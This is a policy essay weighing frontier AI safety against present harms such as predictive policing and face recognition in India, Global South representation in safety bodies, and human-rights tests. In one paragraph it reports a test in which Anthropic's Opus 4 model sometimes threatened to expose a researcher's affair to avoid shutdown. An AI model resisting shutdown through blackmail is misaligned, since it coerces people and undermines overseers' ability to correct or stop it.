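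The frontier agenda's clearest omission is in the scientific assessment that Marda advises. Governments commissioned the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* at Bletchley, and it has sections on bias, privacy and jobs as well as loss of control. But it covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes software built only to map crime. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* justifies this choice on the grounds that the risks of general-purpose AI "have been less studied and understood". The choice is sensible for a scientific review, but a government that took the review for a complete account of AI risk would miss the systems that Marda studied in Delhi and much of what she found in China.

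Budgets would test the crowding-out claim better than speeches or summits. A researcher could compare the staff and funding of equality, privacy and policing regulators before and after 2023, and ask officials which bills they dropped and why. It is plausible that some people lost protection because of the frontier debate, but without such a comparison the critics have not shown it.

### Which harms should come first

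Even if the critics could show that frontier safety crowds out attention to present harms, they would still have to argue that present harms deserve priority. The communiqué's signatories pointed to a decade of evidence about discrimination, privacy and security failures. The open letter gave examples such as workers fired by an algorithm and people unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode. Many of those affected have little influence over the institutions that use the software, so they can't easily protect themselves while politicians attend to something else.

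Evidence of harm is a good reason to act, but a danger shouldn't be dismissed just because it hasn't harmed anyone yet. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, whose author was academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, applies the basic risk-management rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of an event that would kill all 8 billion people alive has an expected loss of 80 million lives, even if future generations count for nothing.

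Müller and Spielkamp distrust this calculation. Nobody has observed enough AI catastrophes to measure how often they happen, so the 1% is an opinion. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction at 5%, which would raise the expected loss to 400 million. Müller and Spielkamp also object that such calculations can make any present injustice look negligible. In their view, a benefit elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

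The objection about rights has force against a government that excuses wrongful arrests by pointing to its work on biological weapons. But people whom an AI-assisted attack might kill also have a right to life, so appealing to rights doesn't by itself show that present harms should come first. Where the next pound should go depends on what it would achieve, which the size of the possible disaster doesn't settle. Making a police force disclose its software might cost little and help some people almost immediately, while a research grant on controlling future models might achieve nothing or a great deal.

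The case for waiting to address frontier risk has also weakened. Brookings reported in 2025 that when Anthropic tested its Opus 4 model in an invented scenario, the model sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's extramarital affair if he shut it down before it finished its task. The same article argued for spending most effort on urgent harms, partly because AI progress seemed to be slowing, but that reason no longer holds.

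The communiqué's signatories argued that institutions built for today's harms would help with later ones, so their case does not depend on slow progress. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* defends a similar view with the history of aviation, in which simple early inspections grew into strict airworthiness rules. However, aviation regulators had decades to learn from crashes whose damage was limited. The analogy works well for police software and hospital systems, but it is much less reassuring about a failure that could be both sudden and irreversible.

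Some people who campaign on frontier risk reject the choice between frontier safety and present harms. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "I do not believe it should be one or the other", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Miotti's example was Grok, a chatbot that had caused a scandal by producing abusive images. The same general-purpose system can write code and make plans, and its developers do not fully understand how it works. In Miotti's view, current harms and the danger from superintelligence therefore have a common source, though they need different remedies in the short term.

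For current harms, Miotti proposed using existing legislation and applying liability, which is close to the first step the communiqué requested. This would help someone harmed by a company's chatbot, but it would do much less for a Delhi resident who is stopped by police because of a hotspot map and can't find out how the map was made.

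## Who sets the safety agenda, and how rights and safety work could fit together

A government's AI safety institute may well test whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon, but it is much less likely to test a crime map in Delhi. Critics blame this partly on who sets the safety agenda, and the membership lists give this view some support.

### Who has a seat

Governments that test advanced AI share their methods through a network founded in 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to a 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Kenya is the only Global South member, unless one counts Singapore, which is very rich. After a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name from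 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report is much broader. The latest edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists 29 countries with nominees on the panel. Nine of them clearly belong to the Global South: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. The count rises to 13 if China, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates are included. But the panel only gives technical feedback. Other people write the report, and none of their listed institutions is based in Africa, Latin America or India. The outside reviewers have become more varied, and for 2026 they included the African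 Centre for Technology Studies and Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation.

Some governments in the Global South now want to do more of the testing themselves. Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported in September that safety had gained momentum after a session between the Kenyan and French presidents. The same month, South Africa's president proposed that BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, set up a body for independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to Whitehead's *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* (2026). The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waits, others will define safety for the developing world.

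### What a test of the model can miss

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo, a Kenyan policy researcher at Research ICT Africa, explains why it matters who tests AI systems. She separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping to build a weapon. Deployment risks come from how an institution uses the system and on whom. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in another country because the surroundings are different.

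She also argues that safety rules rely on institutions that many countries lack. A company's transparency report protects people only if a journalist reads it, a regulator investigates and a court can order the company to stop. Orembo's list of hidden assumptions includes working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and formal jobs that generate records. Subramanian, Dash and Yadav (2026) report in *Contextualising AI governance frameworks for the Global Majority* that speakers at an Indian policy dialogue made much the same point. The refusals of information requests about predictive policing in India show how a disclosure rule can fail even in a country with established courts.

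Some harms fall on both sides of Orembo's distinction. She cites a finding by the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. That is a fault in the model that a laboratory could catch by testing more languages. The Delhi crime map fits her argument better, since there is no chatbot to test and most of the trouble comes from police records and habits.

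Weak institutions would make frontier risks worse too. A country with few hospitals, for example, would suffer more from an engineered epidemic. Orembo's argument therefore gives African governments a reason to care about both kinds of risk, and she calls the frontier concerns legitimate. She proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, because 54 countries can't each build one. She wants it to work with civil society groups, which often hear about harms before officials record them.

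### What happened in New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 is the best test so far of whether Southern leadership changes the agenda. Southern leadership did change it, but not in a way that helps people whose own police are watching them.

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he rejected the complaint that India had abandoned safety. He estimated that more than 60% of the events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. He said that opening with existential risk would have been a mistake in countries where AI could improve basic health care and education.

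His group planned the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of benchmarks and testing methods for places with little money or data. Governments did not commit enough money for it to develop tools of its own. The group also wrote a guidance note on what a national AI policy should cover. Ravindran said almost none of the twenty-two countries that endorsed the note would have done so if it had been prescriptive. Separately, AI companies promised to publish data on how people use their models, though two declined to sign.

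This is a fair answer to the charge that India dropped safety. But the 60% figure is weak evidence, because an event about wider access to AI may have had nothing to do with safety.

In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices*, Amnesty International complained instead that face recognition and automated public services had threatened privacy and social protection in India itself. In 2024 it had documented an automated system in the state of Telangana that excluded thousands of people from help with food, income and housing. Amnesty also called civil society engagement at the summit "woefully absent from the start". Ravindran's account partly supports this criticism. He said that only countries and international organisations belonged to his working group. He meant to make clear that companies had no part in it, but independent groups were not members either. He did say that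 stakeholders from the Global South had contributed to the guidance note.

A month before the summit, Deshmukh and colleagues warned against treating the Global South as a single political subject. Its governments compete for investment and advertise their populations to AI companies as a source of growth. India also exports software platforms to other Southern countries, so it can be a powerful supplier as well as a customer of foreign firms. Within India, a family in Telangana that loses its food aid has different interests from the officials who run the software.

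Ravindran and Amnesty can both be right. He was describing what the delegates discussed and produced, while Amnesty wanted binding limits on how governments use AI, which a voluntary guidance note does not set. More seats for Southern governments would be worth having because they would give India more say over foreign models, but they would not help a protester in Delhi, whose main problem is the Indian state.

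### What human rights law adds

The approach associated with Marda is to use law that binds the state. The best evidence for this comes from two texts. The first, ARTICLE 19's *Governance with teeth* (2019), has no named individual author, so it shows the position of the organisation she worked for. The second text is the outline of *Leap of FATE* (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), a tutorial that Marda taught with Cath-Speth, Latonero and one other colleague at a computer science conference in 2020. Her part covered international human rights law and the responsibilities of states.

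ARTICLE 19 objected to ethical principles mainly because nobody could enforce them. Google, for example, published AI principles after its employees objected to a project on drone targeting, but did not disclose how far the principles affected its work. In a study that ARTICLE 19 cited, telling software engineers to consider their profession's code of ethics had no observed effect on what they did. Human rights law instead identifies rights holders, who are the people affected, and duty bearers, the governments and companies that have obligations to them. It also provides for remedies when a duty bearer fails to meet its obligations.

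Technical work on fairness had a different gap. Campaigners were pressing companies such as IBM and Amazon to make face recognition equally accurate across racial groups. ARTICLE 19 pointed out that even software that achieved this could still threaten privacy and free expression, and do the most damage to groups that the police already watch closely. For predictive policing, it wanted developers to decide who could demand an account of the system and which authority would have to give one.

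Shin, who attended the tutorial, reports in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020) that the speakers argued human rights standards are specific enough for an outsider to assess a company against them. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) describes a survey of 138 papers and abstracts from the 2019 and 2020 ACM FAT conferences, in which only one research paper and two tutorials engaged with human rights scholarship.

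The "teeth" in ARTICLE 19's title refer to human rights enforcement, which is stronger against governments than against companies. For companies, ARTICLE 19 relied heavily on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not a treaty and which no international court enforces. Orembo's argument also applies here, since a right to a remedy is worth little without a working court. But where courts do work, a citizen can have a judge rule on a rights claim, which nobody can do with a company's ethical principles. The Indian Supreme Court's privacy ruling, which cited Marda's work, suggests that this is a realistic hope in India.

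### Four tests for face recognition in Delhi

Human rights law sets four tests that help distinguish the Delhi police's use of face recognition to trace missing children from their use of it to scan crowds at political rallies.

- **Legality:** A clear and public rule must allow the particular use. The Delhi High Court's permission to look for missing children does not cover rallies, so the police would need some other legal basis for scanning them.
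- **Necessity:** The police must show that they need the software for a legitimate aim and that a less intrusive method would not do. Comparing photographs of children in shelters with photographs of missing children might pass. Scanning a whole crowd to find a few suspects is much harder to defend if officers could look for those suspects at home.
- **Proportionality:** The benefit must justify the damage to people's rights, including the rights of people whom the police never stop.
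- **Remedy:** A person whom the software wrongly identifies must be able to find out, challenge the result and have the record corrected.

Accuracy can't settle the question of proportionality, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20,000 people attend a rally and five of them are wanted by the police. The software recognises four of the five and wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the others, so officers receive about 24 alerts, 20 of them wrong. A product that made a tenth as many false matches would produce only two wrong alerts. The police would still have scanned 19,995 people who were not wanted, and some of them may stay away from the next rally.

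The rally use probably fails the legality test, and remedy is also doubtful because of the exemptions in India's data protection law. The search for missing children could pass all four tests if the police kept to that purpose and deleted the images afterwards.

These tests are less helpful for a frontier model that a company hasn't released, because any harm is still in the future. A judge deciding whether a restriction on the model was proportionate would need an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm was, which is the kind of estimate safety researchers produce. Speakers at the dialogue that Subramanian and colleagues described likewise wanted to combine risk management with human rights, because a calculation of harms and benefits can neglect the minimum protections people are owed.

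### Marda's role in the International AI Safety Report

Marda has been a Senior Adviser to every edition of the International AI Safety Report, and was one of 24 in 2026. Senior Advisers review a draft, and the writers incorporate the comments they consider appropriate. Her listing does not show what she advised or whether the writers accepted it.

The space given to the subjects closest to her work has changed a great deal. The table gives approximate lengths for some sections, based on the contents pages.

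| Edition | Bias | Privacy | Global AI divide | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | 2 pages | 1 page | 1 page | 3 pages |
| January 2025 | 8 pages | 5 pages | 4 pages | 10 pages |
| February 2026 | No section | No section | No section | 8 pages |

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* therefore gave bias almost as much space as loss of control. The edition a year later had no separate section on bias. No edition has had a section on surveillance, though the report may discuss it under other headings.

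Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, wrote in his foreword that the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. He said the narrower scope would complement the work of the UN's scientific panel. This division of labour is sensible if governments give the report and the panel equal attention. It also means that the critics' description of the safety agenda fits the 2026 report better than the 2025 one, even though it now fits the summits less well.

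India nominated Ravindran to the advisory panel for the 2024 and 2025 editions. He recommends the earlier version and says he disagrees with many things in the current one, but doesn't specify which. India's technology minister contributed a foreword to the 2026 edition that links safety in the Global South to inclusion and "institutional readiness", which are closer to Orembo's concerns than to most of the chapters that follow.

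### Attempts to join the two fields

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed the research literature and found a lot of safety work on practical problems with current systems. They argued for a pluralistic view of safety, partly because tying the field to existential risk may drive away people who doubt that risk but would support safety measures. Kasirzadeh also helped write the 2026 safety report.

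A more practical attempt began at the New Delhi summit, where research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists the network's first five projects: tests in more languages, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for government purchasing, better evaluation methods, and a study of AI in health information systems.

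Speakers at the launch gave examples of what local researchers might notice. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that a phrase meaning a pregnant woman's waters have broken can be translated literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency. Chenai Chair, who directs an African language project, warned that a farming assistant with a male voice might contribute to violence against women in some households. A laboratory could easily add the phrase to a language test, but it would have to know something about the households to realize that the voice could be a problem.

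None of the five projects is specifically about policing or surveillance. The network is independent of governments, but Ravindran says it has the blessing of India's national AI programme. That may help the network get data and attention, but it could also make it reluctant to investigate the Indian police. Nothing in its short record shows such reluctance.

Widening the definition of safety has drawbacks. At the launch, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, included environmental damage, bias and misinformation. Ravindran counts job losses as a safety issue, and Ravindran's 60% figure shows how easily the category stretches. If safety covers every bad effect of AI, officials can claim that almost anything they do is safety work, and a small institute may spread its staff too thinly to test properly for dangerous capabilities.

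France's state institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish which decision their work will inform and what result would change that decision, AISI reports. Singapore's has written about how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions, rather than the model alone. Such tests would catch some of Orembo's deployment risks. Neither idea requires the two fields to agree on a definition of safety.

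Rights work and safety work could fit together when a public body is about to buy an AI system. If the Delhi police wanted cameras that ran on a general-purpose model, a safety institute could test how often the system made mistakes on Delhi's streets and whether outsiders could take control of it. A court or an independent regulator could then decide whether the police had a lawful and proportionate reason to use it. The system would have to pass both checks. The network's purchasing guidelines are a step towards this, but a police force could ignore them unless the law made such checks compulsory.
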